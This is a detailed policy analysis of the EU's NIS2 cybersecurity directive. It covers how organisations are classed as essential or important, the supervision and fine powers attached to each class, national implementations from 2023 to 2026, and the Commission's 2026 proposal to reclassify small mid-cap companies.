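The size threshold excludes most companies. The European Commission counted about 595,000 companies in food supply, of which only 5,303 were medium-sized or large. A company that belongs to a group may have to count the group's staff and finances as well as its own. The European Parliament and Council let governments relax this rule where it would be disproportionate, for instance if a subsidiary runs separate computer systems.

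A large organisation in an Annex I sector is essential, and other organisations covered by the law are important unless an exception applies. Some are essential whatever their size, including qualified trust service providers, the registries that run internet domains such as .fr, and companies that provide domain name services, which translate web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Central government bodies are also essential, as are organisations that a government has identified as critical under a companion directive on resilience. Telecoms companies are essential if they are medium-sized or larger. These rules keep the old eIDAS division, since a small or medium-sized trust service provider without qualified status is normally an important entity.

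Governments can also move an organisation in a listed sector up to the essential class, even if it is small. They may do so if:

- it is the country's only provider of a service that is essential to critical social or economic activities;
- its failure could significantly affect public safety, public security or public health;
- its failure could create a significant systemic risk, especially across borders;
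- it has particular national or regional importance for its sector or for others that depend on it.

A government may also decide that all the operators it had identified under the old rules are essential. Article 3 gives it no equivalent power to downgrade an organisation to important, though in 2026 the Commission proposed moving some companies between classes.

### Three examples

An electricity supplier with 120 staff, a turnover of €400 million and a balance sheet total of €150 million would be an essential entity. Energy is in Annex I, and the company counts as large because it exceeds both financial limits, even though it has fewer than 250 staff.

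A hospital with 200 staff, a turnover of €25 million and a balance sheet total of €20 million is also in an Annex I sector, but it is only medium-sized. It is therefore an important entity unless its government classifies it as essential, perhaps because it has the only emergency department in a remote region. City ownership would not change this, because Article 2 sets aside the general EU rule that a company with at least a quarter of its capital or voting rights in public hands usually cannot count as small or medium-sized. Under that rule, many modest public hospitals would have counted as large.

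A food manufacturer with 3,000 staff is large, but it is an important entity because food is in Annex II, and it would remain one if it doubled in size. A government could still classify it as essential if, for example, it were the country's only producer of a formula that some sick babies need.

The hospital and the food manufacturer would each have been essential under one of the earlier drafts.

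| Organisation | Commission proposal, December 2020 | Council presidency draft, September 2021 | Final law, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large electricity supplier | Essential | Essential | Essential |
| Medium-sized hospital | Essential | Important | Important |
| Large food manufacturer | Important | Essential | Important |

### Size and sector as measures of harm

NIS2 puts the hospital and the food manufacturer in the same class, although patients may be in danger within hours if the hospital's systems fail, while shops can usually sell a competitor's products if the manufacturer's do. The harm from a failure depends on how many people rely on the service, how quickly they suffer without it, whether they can get it elsewhere and which other services fail with it. An organisation's sector is a partial guide to these factors, but its number of staff is a very poor one. An internet exchange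 point, where networks pass traffic to one another, might handle much of a small country's traffic with thirty employees, yet it would normally be outside NIS2 unless the government brought it in.

The Czech government made this objection in its June 2021 comments. It argued that size did not properly reflect an organisation's importance and that the rule would burden authorities with many companies that mattered little. It also predicted that companies would restructure to escape the law, that some would be covered only because they belonged to a larger group, and that those near the threshold would keep moving in and out of the law's scope.

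The definitions deal with some of the practical complaints. Splitting a company in two achieves little if each half still has to count the other's staff. Under the general EU definition, a company changes category only after it has been above or below a threshold for two years in a row. This should prevent most of the repeated switching between categories, if authorities apply that part of the definition too. The definitions don't answer the main objection, that size is a poor guide to importance.

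The European Commission acknowledged that size was "not necessarily an ideal stand-alone criterion", but considered it a "meaningful proxy" and, above all, a clear one. The number of people served is closer to what matters, and governments had used it for waterworks under the first directive, but their thresholds differed by a factor of fifty. The Commission also considered common EU thresholds for each sector, but expected governments to argue over them for a long time. In its survey, 67% of authorities thought that a general duty for all organisations above a certain size could improve on the existing system. This is evidence of frustration with the national lists, but the Commission offered no data on how closely size tracks harm.

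Its answer is convincing on who should come under the law at all. A company needs to know whether it has security duties without waiting for the government to tell it, and the national lists had failed badly at this. The answer is less convincing on the line between essential and important entities. An authority could draw that line case by case and companies would still know their basic duties. The power to move organisations up from important to essential already partly allows this.

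A crude line also does less damage in NIS2 than in a law that gives each class different duties, as the AI Act does with its computing threshold. A hospital wrongly classed as important must still have backups and report incidents, but it loses the chance of an inspection before something goes wrong.

Authorities can give low priority to an essential entity that poses little risk, and governments can reclassify an important entity as essential if it poses a great deal. Both decisions depend on knowing which organisations a country can't do without. In 2020, five governments had each identified at most one essential operator in their entire health sector, so probably not all of them will use the power to reclassify well.

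## What authorities may do to essential and to important entities under the 2022 text

Articles 32 and 33 of NIS2 list the ways authorities may check on essential and important entities. Both lists are minimums, so a government can give its authorities further powers. The table compares the two lists, using the consolidated text in EUR-Lex (2022), the EU's online database of laws. Authorities need a trigger before using any of the powers in the last column.

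| Power | Essential entities | Important entities, after a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections and off-site supervision | Yes | Yes |
| Random checks | Yes | No |
| Regular security audits | Yes | No |
| Targeted security audits | Yes | Yes |
| Ad hoc audits | Yes | No |
| Security scans | Yes | Yes |
| Requests for information about security measures, including written policies | Yes | Yes |
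| Requests for access to data and documents | Yes | Yes |
| Requests for evidence that policies are in use, such as audit results | Yes | Yes |

Off-site supervision is work that an authority can do from its own office, such as reading documents. A security scan is an automated search of a company's systems for known weaknesses. A targeted audit focuses on areas identified through a risk assessment or similar information. An ad hoc audit is a one-off, for example after a serious incident.

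Authorities cannot order ad hoc audits of important entities, but this makes little practical difference. If attackers shut down a food company that had neglected its security, the authority can order a targeted audit that examines much the same things. The lack of random checks and regular audits matters more, because an authority would use those two powers when it had no reason to suspect a problem. The main difference between the classes is therefore which companies an inspector may visit and when.

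Some limits on authorities apply to both classes. An authority that asks for information must state its purpose and specify what it wants. Its scans must follow risk criteria that are "objective, non-discriminatory, fair and transparent". *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (2025), a paper on how five EU laws treat risk, notes that NIS2 doesn't define words such as "non-discriminatory". An authority would probably meet the criteria if it scanned every energy company for a newly discovered flaw, but might not if it kept scanning a single company without explaining why.

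### How little it takes to trigger supervision

A log file showing that a company had concealed an attack would count as "evidence" under Article 33. Outdated software on its public website might be an "indication", and an email from a former employee would be "information". The word "allegedly" in the article lowers the threshold further, because the authority can start investigating before anyone has proved that the company broke the rules.

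Recital 122 of the preamble lists possible sources of a trigger but sets no further conditions. In the EUR-Lex text, neither it nor Article 33 requires a second source, a named informant or a minimum level of seriousness.

The suspicion must concern a particular company. Suppose a survey found that half of all food manufacturers never tested their backups. An authority would have good reason to worry about the sector, but it probably wouldn't have grounds to inspect every manufacturer, because the survey would not suggest that any particular one had broken the law.

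Authorities may also be able to look for triggers. Under the recital, a trigger can come from publicly available information, and some websites publish lists of outdated servers that anyone can search. An official who looked up important entities on such a site would be relying on public information, even though the search was proactive. Article 33 does require a trigger before an authority scans the companies' systems directly. The directive doesn't settle how far an authority can go in searching public sources.

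Article 33 requires authorities to act "where necessary" once a trigger exists, but does not explicitly ban them from acting sooner. The limit on earlier action comes from the term "ex post" in the article and from recital 122, which describes a "light, ex post only" regime. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind anyone by themselves, and Article 5 lets governments adopt stricter rules. Governments therefore have some room to supervise important entities more actively.

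A company may find it hard to challenge an inspection prompted by a weak tip. The directive requires authorities to give detailed reasons for enforcement measures, such as orders and fines, but does not require them to disclose the tip behind an inspection. National procedural law may give the company more protection.

### Why an essential entity may never have an audit

Article 31 lets authorities prioritise their work by risk, so some essential entities may not be audited, even though authorities have the power to carry out regular audits. Recital 124 suggests that authorities accompany their risk categories with a work programme and review their approach regularly.

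Suppose an authority is responsible for 600 essential entities and has enough staff for 30 full audits a year. It might divide them like this:

| Risk category | Entities | Time between audits | Audits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 3 years | 20 |
| Medium | 100 | 10 years | 10 |
| Low | 440 | No audits planned | 0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the essential entities could expect no audit. This would probably be lawful if the categories reflected risk and the authority supervised the low-risk group in some other way, such as by requesting documents. Without such supervision, a low-risk essential entity would be in much the same position as an important one, and the authority would find its faults only after a complaint or an incident.

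Random checks could fill part of the gap, but the authority would need many of them. If it gave three of its 30 audits to low-risk entities chosen by lot, each entity would have about a 0.7% chance of being audited in a given year. In the earlier example of the company that neglected its backups, deterrence required a chance of just over 8%, which would mean checking about 36 of the 440 entities each year. That many full audits would exceed the authority's capacity, but shorter checks might be feasible. For instance, an official could ask each company to show that it had restored a file from a backup in the past month.

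Authorities can rank their work on important entities in the same way. An authority with forty tips and time for ten investigations may start with the tips that suggest the greatest risk. A trigger therefore makes an investigation possible, but a credible complaint about a small waste company could still be given the lowest priority.

### Who pays for an audit

When an independent body carries out a targeted audit, the authority receives the results and the audited company pays, unless the authority decides otherwise in "duly substantiated cases". This rule is the same for essential and important entities. It does not specify who pays for other audits, such as those by the authority's own staff.

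An important entity might therefore have to pay for an audit because of a tip that turns out to be wrong. An authority could avoid this by starting with a cheaper step, such as requesting the relevant records, or by using the exception to cover the cost when a complaint proves groundless.

The directive doesn't specify who chooses the independent auditor. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat showed that auditors report more truthfully when the company they audit neither picks nor pays them, so an authority could at least pick the auditor itself. It should also be careful about what the audit covers, because Article 32 allows a targeted audit to be based on the company's own risk assessment. If the company has overlooked a danger, the assessment will omit it, and an auditor who follows the assessment may miss it too.

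Under a proposal that the European Commission published in January 2026, authorities could no longer subject a company to regular or targeted audits on security requirements that a certificate under an EU scheme showed it met. Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes targeted amendments to NIS2 to simplify compliance* notes that authorities could still use inspections, scans and requests for information. They could also still order ad hoc audits of essential entities, because those audits come under a separate point of Article 32. Important entities are not subject to ad hoc audits, so an authority with a credible tip about a certified food company could inspect it but could not order an audit of anything the certificate covered.

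The same proposal would generally treat companies slightly above medium size as important entities, even in the more critical sectors. They would keep their security duties but would no longer face random checks or regular audits.

### Orders, suspensions and bans on managers

After finding a breach of the law, authorities can take most of the same steps against essential and important entities. They can warn the entity, order it to fix the problem by a set date, make it carry out an auditor's recommendations, or require it to tell its customers about a serious threat. They can also make it publish aspects of the breach, and can impose a fine or ask a court to do so.

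The procedure is also the same for essential and important entities. An authority must send the company its preliminary findings and allow a reasonable time for a reply, but it can skip this step if the delay would hinder immediate action to prevent or respond to an incident. It must consider, among other things, how long the breach lasted, how much damage it caused, whether it was deliberate and how well the people responsible cooperated. Some conduct always counts as serious, including repeated breaches, failure to report a significant incident and giving false information about security measures.

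Article 32 adds three measures for essential entities. An authority can appoint a monitoring officer with clearly defined tasks to oversee the company's compliance for a fixed period. It can also have a licence or certificate temporarily suspended, and it can ask the relevant court or other body to temporarily bar a chief executive or legal representative from managing the company.

Recital 133 describes suspensions and bans as a last resort, for use after the other measures have failed. If an electricity supplier ignores an order to repair a dangerous weakness, for example, the authority must first set a deadline for the repair. If the supplier misses it, the authority can seek a suspension or a ban, which must end once the supplier has made the repair.

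Suspending the licence of a company that people depend on could cause the disruption that NIS2 is meant to prevent. No authority would lightly stop a city's main electricity supplier from operating because it had failed to update its software. A ban on the chief executive is probably a more credible threat, since the supplier could keep operating under someone else.

The directive provides for no such suspension or ban at important entities, although their managers can still be liable for failing in their duties. The top of the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite described is therefore missing for them. If an important entity accepts a fine but still refuses to fix the problem, the authority can issue further orders and fines. Some national laws may also let the authority charge a penalty for each period the breach continues, which Article 34 permits for both essential and important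 entities.

A central government ministry is an essential entity, so an authority can inspect it at any time. However, the rules on suspensions and bans do not apply to public administration, and each government decides whether its public bodies can be fined. A ministry may therefore be subject to the strictest supervision in NIS2 but face lighter penalties for breaking the rules than a food manufacturer would.

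### The maximum fines

Article 34 sets minimum levels for the maximum fines in national law. For breaches of the security and reporting duties, the maximum for an essential entity must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For an important entity it must be at least €7 million or 1.4%. If T is turnover in the previous financial year, the two ceilings are:

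Essential entity: max(€10 million, 0.02 × T)

Important entity: max(€7 million, 0.014 × T)

| Worldwide turnover | 2% of turnover | Ceiling for an essential entity | 1.4% of turnover | Ceiling for an important entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €400 million | €8 million | €10 million | €5.6 million | €7 million |
| €1 billion | €20 million | €20 million | €14 million | €14 million |

In both classes, the percentage exceeds the fixed amount once turnover passes €500 million, so an important entity's ceiling is always 70% of that for an essential entity with the same turnover. Governments can set higher maximums. Fines must be proportionate to the case, and most would presumably be far below the maximum.

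The relevant turnover is that of the "undertaking" to which the company belongs. Recital 130 takes this term from EU competition law, where an undertaking can include a parent company and the other businesses the parent controls. A food company with a turnover of €60 million that belongs to a €1 billion group could therefore face a fine of up to €14 million, nearly a quarter of its own turnover.

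The lower ceiling on fines applies to important entities, whose breaches are less likely to come to light. This is the opposite of Shavell's rule for damages, under which payments should be higher when the chance of having to pay is lower. A smaller fine can still make sense if breaches by important entities do less harm, which is the assumption behind the two classes. But it does little to deter a company from neglecting something that outsiders rarely notice.

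The company in the earlier example saves €200,000 a year by neglecting its backups, with a 2% yearly chance that a signal reaches the authority. If it is an important entity with a turnover of €400 million, even the maximum fine of €7 million gives an expected penalty of only €140,000 a year. If it were an essential entity that was never inspected, the €10 million maximum would give an expected penalty of €200,000, equal to its savings. A 10% yearly chance of inspection would raise that to €1.18 million. The possibility of inspection therefore adds much more to the expected penalty than the extra €3 million on the maximum fine.

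Article 35 prevents some double fines for both essential and important entities. If a breach of NIS2 also leads to a leak of personal data and the data protection authority fines the company, the NIS2 authority cannot fine the company for the same conduct, but it can still order the company to improve its security.

### Two companies with the same missing update

Suppose a large electricity supplier (an essential entity) and a large food manufacturer (an important entity) each have a turnover of €400 million and use the same gateway, a device that lets employees log in from home. Six months ago, the gateway's maker released an update to fix a flaw that lets attackers in without a password. Neither company has installed it, and no attacker has yet used the flaw against either.

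A missing update isn't always a breach, since a company might have turned off the faulty feature while it tested the update. But if these two companies have no routine for keeping track of updates, both have probably broken Article 21 in the same way.

The authority that supervises the electricity supplier can choose the company for a random check in March. The inspector asks for a list of systems reachable from the internet, sees that the gateway is out of date and asks how the company keeps track of updates. The authority can then order the company to install the update and set up a proper routine for tracking future ones. Because an attack could come at any time, the authority might be able to order the update without waiting for the company's comments.

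In March the food manufacturer's authority has no trigger, so it can't select the company for a check. Under reactive supervision, the authority might find the weakness only after attackers have caused damage, although scans, tips and incident reports could alert it earlier.

Scans are the strongest part of that reply. The national incident response team, or CSIRT, may scan the gateway from outside, notice the old software and warn the manufacturer. A sensible company would then install the update, and the authority would not need to get involved. If the company ignored the warning, it would also break its duty to correct known faults promptly, and the authority could act if it learned of the warning. Article 13 requires CSIRTs and authorities to cooperate, but it doesn't specifically require a CSIRT to pass on its scan results. Some CSIRTs may hesitate to do so because they fear companies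 will stop confiding in them.

A tip could come from an IT contractor or a customer. For example, a hospital group that buys meals from the manufacturer has to consider the security of its direct suppliers, so it might ask about updates, get a poor answer and tell the authority. The tip would be enough for an inspection, even though nobody had been harmed.

Incident reports are of limited help here. If attackers use the flaw against a third company, its report may help the CSIRT warn everyone else that the gateway is dangerous. But the report won't show that the food manufacturer has one, so someone still has to work out that the warning applies to it. The manufacturer's own report would probably come after attackers had got in. It might still arrive before the worst of the damage, since companies must also report incidents that could cause severe disruption but haven't yet.

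The manufacturer could also notice a failed break-in and voluntarily report it as a near miss. Under Article 30, the report can't lead to additional obligations for the company. It is unclear whether an authority could still treat the report as a trigger for supervision. Allowing this would give companies a reason not to report near misses, but prohibiting it would force the authority to ignore one of the few early signs it was likely to get.

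If each company's missing update is instead on an internal server that controls production or billing and can't be reached from the internet, the ways of finding the fault change considerably.

| Source of information | Gateway facing the internet | Server inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| CSIRT scan on its own initiative | Could find the fault | Could not find it |
| Public lists of outdated systems | Could reveal it | Could not reveal it |
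| Another company's incident report | Warns about the product, but not about who uses it | Same |
| Tip from an employee or contractor | Could reveal it | Could reveal it |
| The company's own incident report | Usually after attackers have got in | Same |
| Random check or regular audit, for essential entities only | Could find it | Could find it |

A CSIRT will also check a company's systems for serious weaknesses on request, but a company that doesn't track its updates is unlikely to ask.

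The objection is therefore too broad for the gateway, where an early warning could come in several ways, though it has to come quickly because attackers can run the same scans. It is mostly right for the internal server, where the food manufacturer's authority would probably have to rely on an insider who understood the problem and was willing to report it.

The authority supervising the electricity supplier could find the internal fault without such help, but only if it chose to inspect the company and the inspector looked at the right server. If the supplier were among the 440 low-risk entities in the earlier example, its fault could go unnoticed for as long as the food manufacturer's.

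## How member states have applied the split, 2023 to 2026

Most governments missed the October 2024 deadline for writing NIS2 into national law. National laws often depart from the directive's rule that essential and important entities have the same duties but are supervised differently. Hungary audits both classes alike, while Italy and the Czech Republic give them different security requirements.

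### Late laws

In November 2024 the European Commission sent 23 of the 27 governments a letter of formal notice, the first step in proceedings against a country that has not implemented EU law. In May 2025 it sent 19 of them a further warning. Eleven of the 19 then adopted the rules, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors*.

*NIS2 across the EU* (2026), a survey by the law firm Fieldfisher, lists 22 countries that had a NIS2 law in late April 2026 and five that had only a draft: France, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Spain. The 22 include Austria, whose law was not due to take effect until 1 October.

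On 8 July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice. It asked the court to impose a lump sum on each country, plus a daily penalty until that country reports a complete law, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. Luxembourg was not among them, presumably because it had passed its law by then. The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) reported in late August that Ireland was still not compliant.

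A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026), Ireland's bill was still a draft when the country was referred to the court. A large Irish food manufacturer therefore had no NIS2 duties, and no authority could have inspected it under NIS2, even after a credible tip. Nobody in Ireland could yet carry out the checks described in the Irish cybersecurity centre's side-by-side list of powers.

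The delay probably affects important entities more than essential ones. National laws based on the 2016 directive still cover many power companies and hospitals, but that directive did not cover food manufacturers or carmakers.

Fieldfisher names Latvia and Hungary as examples of countries that have passed laws but still face proceedings because those laws may not fully comply with the directive.

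### Most entities are in the important class

Italy's cybersecurity agency, ACN, counted more than 20,000 organisations under NIS2 in the spring of 2025, of which more than 5,000 were essential. The German government expected its own law to cover about 8,250 essential and 21,600 important entities. Important entities make up roughly three-quarters of the total in both the Italian count and the German forecast.

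In 2020 the Commission expected important entities, which are supervised reactively, to make up about 39% of the total. In Italy and Germany, at least, they are now the majority, probably because later negotiations shrank the essential class.

### Five national designs

Belgium's law, which has applied since October 2024, clearly maintains the split. Every essential entity must undergo a regular conformity assessment, which checks its security against a recognised standard. The entity can use either CyberFundamentals, a framework from the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB), or the international standard ISO 27001. An accredited private body carries out the assessment, or the entity can ask the CCB to inspect it instead. The first results were due in April 2026, and full certification is due a year later.

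Important entities in Belgium may volunteer for an assessment, and those that obtain a certificate are presumed to comply with the law. No essential entity should go unchecked, but all of them must pay for recurring assessments, including those that pose little risk.

Germany took nearly the opposite approach. Its law, in force since December 2025, requires proof of compliance every three years only from operators of critical facilities, such as large power plants and waterworks. The federal cybersecurity authority, the BSI, chooses whom to check among other essential entities. It has to consider how exposed the organisation is to risk, how large it is, and how likely and serious an incident would be. An essential entity that operates no critical facility may therefore wait a very long time for a check.

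The BSI may check an important entity once facts justify the assumption that it is not meeting its duties properly or at all. It can then use the same powers as for essential entities. The German wording seems narrower than NIS2's "evidence, indication or information". An anonymous email about a company's untested backups is clearly information, but a cautious official might want something more concrete before treating it as a fact that meets the German test. How much difference this makes will depend on the BSI and, ultimately, the courts.

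Italy also kept reactive supervision for important entities, but it set fewer requirements for them than for essential entities. ACN's baseline rules of April 2025 contain 43 measures with 116 detailed requirements for essential entities, and 37 measures with 87 requirements for important ones. This is compatible with Article 21, which requires proportionate measures, but it means that an Italian company that moves between the two classes gains or loses 29 requirements as well as the possibility of a random check.

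The Czech Republic is more explicit about giving the two classes different duties. Its law, in force since November 2025, has a "regime of higher obligations" and a "regime of lower obligations", which roughly match the two NIS2 classes. Each has its own decree on security measures, and the decree for the lower regime is simpler. The lighter duties are one way for the Czech government to accommodate the size rule, which it opposed in 2021.

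Hungary's supervision rules went beyond the directive. Its cybersecurity act, the *2024. évi LXIX. törvény* (2024), has two lists of sectors, which Hungarian officials call "highly risky" and "risky". According to a presentation by SZTFH, the authority that supervises most private companies under the act, companies on both lists must be audited, and only micro-enterprises are exempt. A company that began operating after the start of 2025 must sign a contract with a registered auditor within 120 days of registration and complete its first audit within two years. Companies that already existed had until 30 June 2026. Audits are then required every two years.

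SZTFH can also carry out its own regular, ad hoc and targeted checks, ask for the evidence behind an audit report, set the aims of a company's next audit and order an extra one. Its presentation does not distinguish between essential and important entities for any of these powers. The two classes appear only in the table of fines, where a company that fails to run a proper risk management system faces the directive's higher ceiling if it is essential and the lower one if it is important.

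| Country | Routine checks of essential entities | Routine checks of important entities | Do the security requirements differ by class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Regular assessment of all | Voluntary | The level expected depends on risk |
| Germany | Every three years for critical facilities, otherwise at the BSI's choice | None | Mostly the same, with additions for critical facilities |
| Italy | Possible at any time | None | Yes, 116 requirements against 87 |
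| Czech Republic | Possible at any time | Possible, with lighter duties to check | Yes, under separate decrees |
| Hungary | Audit every two years | Audit every two years | The level depends on how sensitive the systems are |

The food manufacturer with 3,000 staff from the earlier example would be an important entity in both Germany and Hungary. If it has an outdated server deep inside its network, a German official will probably learn of it only from an insider or after an attack, whereas in Hungary an auditor should be looking at the company's systems within two years.

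### Hungary's first audit round

Hungary is the best available test of what happens when a country checks important entities without waiting for a sign of trouble. In the spring of 2026, Olivér Bor, who leads NIS2 work at the consultancy EY, reported that SZTFH's register held about 3,000 organisations and that auditors had finished only 20% of the first round of audits. That left some 2,400 for the last few months. Bor also said that there were too few auditors and that companies' readiness varied widely.

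In early June the science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, put the number of companies that had to pass the audit by the end of the month higher, at about 4,000, according to ProfitLine.hu's *Június 30-ig kell teljesíteni a magyarországi vállalkozásoknak a NIS2 kiberbiztonsági auditot* (2026). Around 1,300 of them had learned only in the previous few weeks that the law applied to them.

SZTFH's assessment in July was much more positive. Portfolio.hu's *Akár 150 milliós bírság is jöhet* (2026) quotes it as saying that most of the more than 2,500 organisations concerned had met the deadline and passed. The rest could face warnings or fines of up to 150 million forints, about €400,000.

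If 4,000 companies had the duty and SZTFH counted only 2,500, the good result may apply only to companies that were already paying attention. Some of the missing 1,500 may have had a later deadline or turned out not to be covered. The late rush is another reason for caution, because an auditor with many clients and a fixed deadline has less time to look for problems such as an untested backup.

SZTFH's totals also combine essential and important entities, so the audit round provides little evidence of how the two classes compare. If important entities had failed twice as often as essential ones, that would have been a strong argument against leaving them to reactive supervision. If they had done equally well, the Hungarian audits of important entities would look like a poor use of money.

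It does show one advantage of a compulsory audit, which is that the authority can see who hasn't had one. On 1 July SZTFH could do this by comparing its register with the audit reports it had received. An authority that waits for tips learns nothing from a company's silence. Under that approach, many of the 1,300 latecomers might have gone on for years without knowing they had any duties, because an informant is unlikely to report a company for breaking a law that its own staff have never heard of.

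The audits should also deter neglect, at least on paper. Take the earlier company that saved €200,000 a year by neglecting its backups and had a 2% yearly chance of a signal reaching the authority. An audit every two years is an average of half an audit a year. If the auditor notices the neglected backups half the time, the yearly chance of discovery from audits is 25%, and the total is:

d = 1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.25) = 26.5%

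With the €2 million penalty from that example, the expected cost of neglect is €530,000 a year, well above the saving. But the calculation overstates how well the Hungarian system deters neglect, because the company knows roughly when the auditor will come. It can restore a few files the week before and go back to its old habits afterwards, which would be harder to do with random checks.

### Who the Hungarian auditors work for

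Hungarian companies choose and pay their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. SZTFH also caps the price of the audit, which protects companies from overcharging in a market with few auditors, whereas the Gujarat reform raised the fee. SZTFH's right to ask for the evidence behind a report may be the most useful safeguard. Auditors would have to take it seriously if SZTFH reviewed a random sample of reports every year.

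Until June 2026, the government also restricted who could do the most valuable audits. Hungary sorts companies into low, significant and high risk categories, and only one firm, Hunguard, could audit the high category, according to PCWPlus.hu's *Vége a kiváltságnak a kiberbiztonsági auditoknál*. A decree then removed the extra conditions that had kept out other registered auditors. hvg.hu's *A NER bánhatja* (2026) reports that Tanács thought there were too few auditors and promised lower costs and faster handling.

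Both promises are plausible, since companies had been waiting for auditors. But a company that can pick from many auditors can also look for a lenient one. The old rule prevented this by permitting only one auditor, though it had few other advantages. Opening the market therefore makes SZTFH's rechecks more important.

Penalties may turn out to be the weakest part of Hungary's approach. In slides, Bor (2025) linked the absence of sanctions to companies' confidence that they would be all right. SZTFH's table lists a maximum fine of 5 million forints (well under €15,000) for failing to report an incident, which seems to be less than a decent audit costs. Article 34 of NIS2 requires the maximum for that violation to be at least €7 million, even for an important entity.

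### Results elsewhere

Most other countries have had little time to produce results. The first Belgian assessments were due in April 2026. Italian entities generally had until October 2026 to put ACN's baseline measures in place, and the German law is only a year old. So far, authorities have mostly registered organisations and explained the rules.

There are no EU-wide figures yet on how many important entities authorities have investigated, what prompted the investigations (incident reports or tips, for example), or how many orders and fines followed. There is also no EU-wide count of supervisors. The latest broad evidence on staffing is the survey for the 2020 review, done before authorities had so many more organisations to supervise.

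Authorities may be enforcing the law even where no fines have been reported. A warning letter can get a company to fix its backups without appearing in a public table, and Ayres and Braithwaite would want authorities to begin that way. But the 2016 directive also went years without a known penalty, in that case because supervision was weak.

### The plan to move companies out of the essential class

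In January 2026, before several governments had finished writing NIS2 into national law, the Commission proposed changing it. The proposal adds a new size category, the "small mid-cap", for companies slightly too large to count as medium-sized enterprises. Freshfields, a law firm, gives the limits as fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet total of up to €129 million. Small mid-caps in the more critical sectors would generally become important entities.

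The lower limit for NIS2 coverage would stay the same. These companies would no longer face random checks, regular audits or temporary bans on their managers, and their maximum fines would be 30% lower.

A private hospital with 600 staff, a turnover of €70 million and a balance sheet total of €50 million is classed as essential today because it has more than 249 staff, but it would move to the important class. The electricity supplier from the earlier example, with 120 staff, a turnover of €400 million and a balance sheet total of €150 million, would stay essential because it exceeds both financial limits. If its balance sheet total were €120 million, it would move to the important class, because a company has to stay within only one of the two limits.

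The Commission estimates that about 22,500 small mid-caps would benefit. TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk suppliers* reports that the NIS2 changes would relieve 28,700 companies in total, including 6,200 micro and small ones. Subtracting those 6,200 leaves 22,500, so the total probably includes the small mid-caps.

At least a third of essential entities would move, even by the Commission's 2020 estimate of 67,000, which was probably too high. *Cybersecurity*, a heise online report, notes that the plan arrived when Germany had barely completed its own law.

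In the preamble, the European Commission said the change would reduce the burden of compliance for companies and of supervision for authorities. It did not argue there that a failure at a small mid-cap would do less harm than one at a larger company. Governments could still classify a hospital as essential if its failure would endanger public health.

This may save authorities little supervision work. An authority that already sorts essential entities by risk spends little time on the lowest-risk ones and does not audit them, so it would save almost nothing if those were the companies that moved. It would save substantial work only on companies it had judged risky enough to audit, which are the ones it has most reason to keep checking. Savings for companies are more plausible, since essential entities often have to document their compliance regularly even without an inspection.

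What a company would gain depends heavily on where it is:

- In Belgium it would no longer need regular conformity assessments, which is a substantial saving.
- In Germany the BSI would need facts before checking it, but it might never have been checked in any case.
- In Italy it would drop from 116 requirements to 87, unless ACN changed its lists.
- In Hungary it would still need an audit every two years, and the main change would be a lower maximum fine.

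Another provision in the proposal could have the opposite effect. It would let governments require both essential and important entities to obtain an EU certificate showing that their security meets the standard. A country that used this power on important entities would be checking them routinely, even if the directive still called their supervision reactive. Certification bodies would carry out the checks, and authorities could not then audit whatever the certificate covered, so much would depend on how good those bodies were.

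### Objections and timetable

The loudest objections to the package concern its main part, a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU identify high-risk suppliers and countries and exclude them from important supply chains. The Dutch justice minister, David van Weel, told parliament in June that the criteria were not clear enough and that the consequences could be far-reaching. Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026) reports that a study commissioned by the Netherlands China Business Council, which has an obvious interest in the result, put the first-year cost to Dutch businesses at between €290 million and €2.2 billion.

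The reclassification of small mid-caps has attracted far less attention. In a parallel set of laws, European Parliament committees want a broader definition of these companies than the Commission does. *Simplified rules for small "mid-cap" companies* (2026) describes the committees' definition as fewer than 1,000 staff and either up to €200 million in turnover or up to €172 million in assets. This would not automatically change NIS2, because the proposed NIS2 amendment refers to the Commission's 2025 definition. But if Parliament wanted the same limits everywhere, even more companies would leave the essential class.

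One argument against reclassifying small mid-caps is that authorities could no longer inspect them at random in countries that follow the directive closely. Random inspections did some good in California's dangerous industries, and small mid-caps in energy or health are the closest equivalent in cybersecurity. Many are big enough for an attack to hurt a whole region, but they may not have the security staff of a national operator. Occasional random checks would let an authority find out how these companies were doing while leaving most of them alone.

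Progress on amending NIS2 has been slow. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026) shows that by late May the governments' working party had spent its time on the revised Cybersecurity Act and was only about to start reading the NIS2 amendments. Governments had welcomed the general aims, though several had asked the Council's lawyers to check the legal basis. Ireland, which the Commission was taking to court over NIS2, took over as chair of the talks for the second half of 2026.

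The Czech Green Markéta Gregorová is in charge of the file in Parliament's industry committee. The committee is provisionally due to vote in January 2027 and the full Parliament in March (Tar and Newman, 2026, *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework*). Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a text. Governments would have a year to write the changes into national law (National Law Review), so the hospital with 600 staff will probably remain classed as essential until at least 2028.

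### Adaptation or loss of harmonisation

The Commission wanted NIS2 to end the large differences between member states under the first directive. Only some of the new differences under NIS2 count as a failure.

NIS2's rules on who must comply are a clear improvement on those of the first NIS directive. The same size rule now applies to a waterworks in every country that has passed a law implementing NIS2. Governments can still add organisations, but they can no longer leave out nearly an entire sector.

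National supervision varies a great deal, for decent reasons. Germany's BSI may have close to 30,000 organisations to watch, too many to audit itself, and a two-year cycle would require private auditors to complete about 15,000 audits a year. Hungary has a few thousand organisations and still struggled to find enough auditors. Belgium could build on an existing certification framework. It would also be strange to stop Hungary from checking its food companies because Germany lacks the capacity to check its own.

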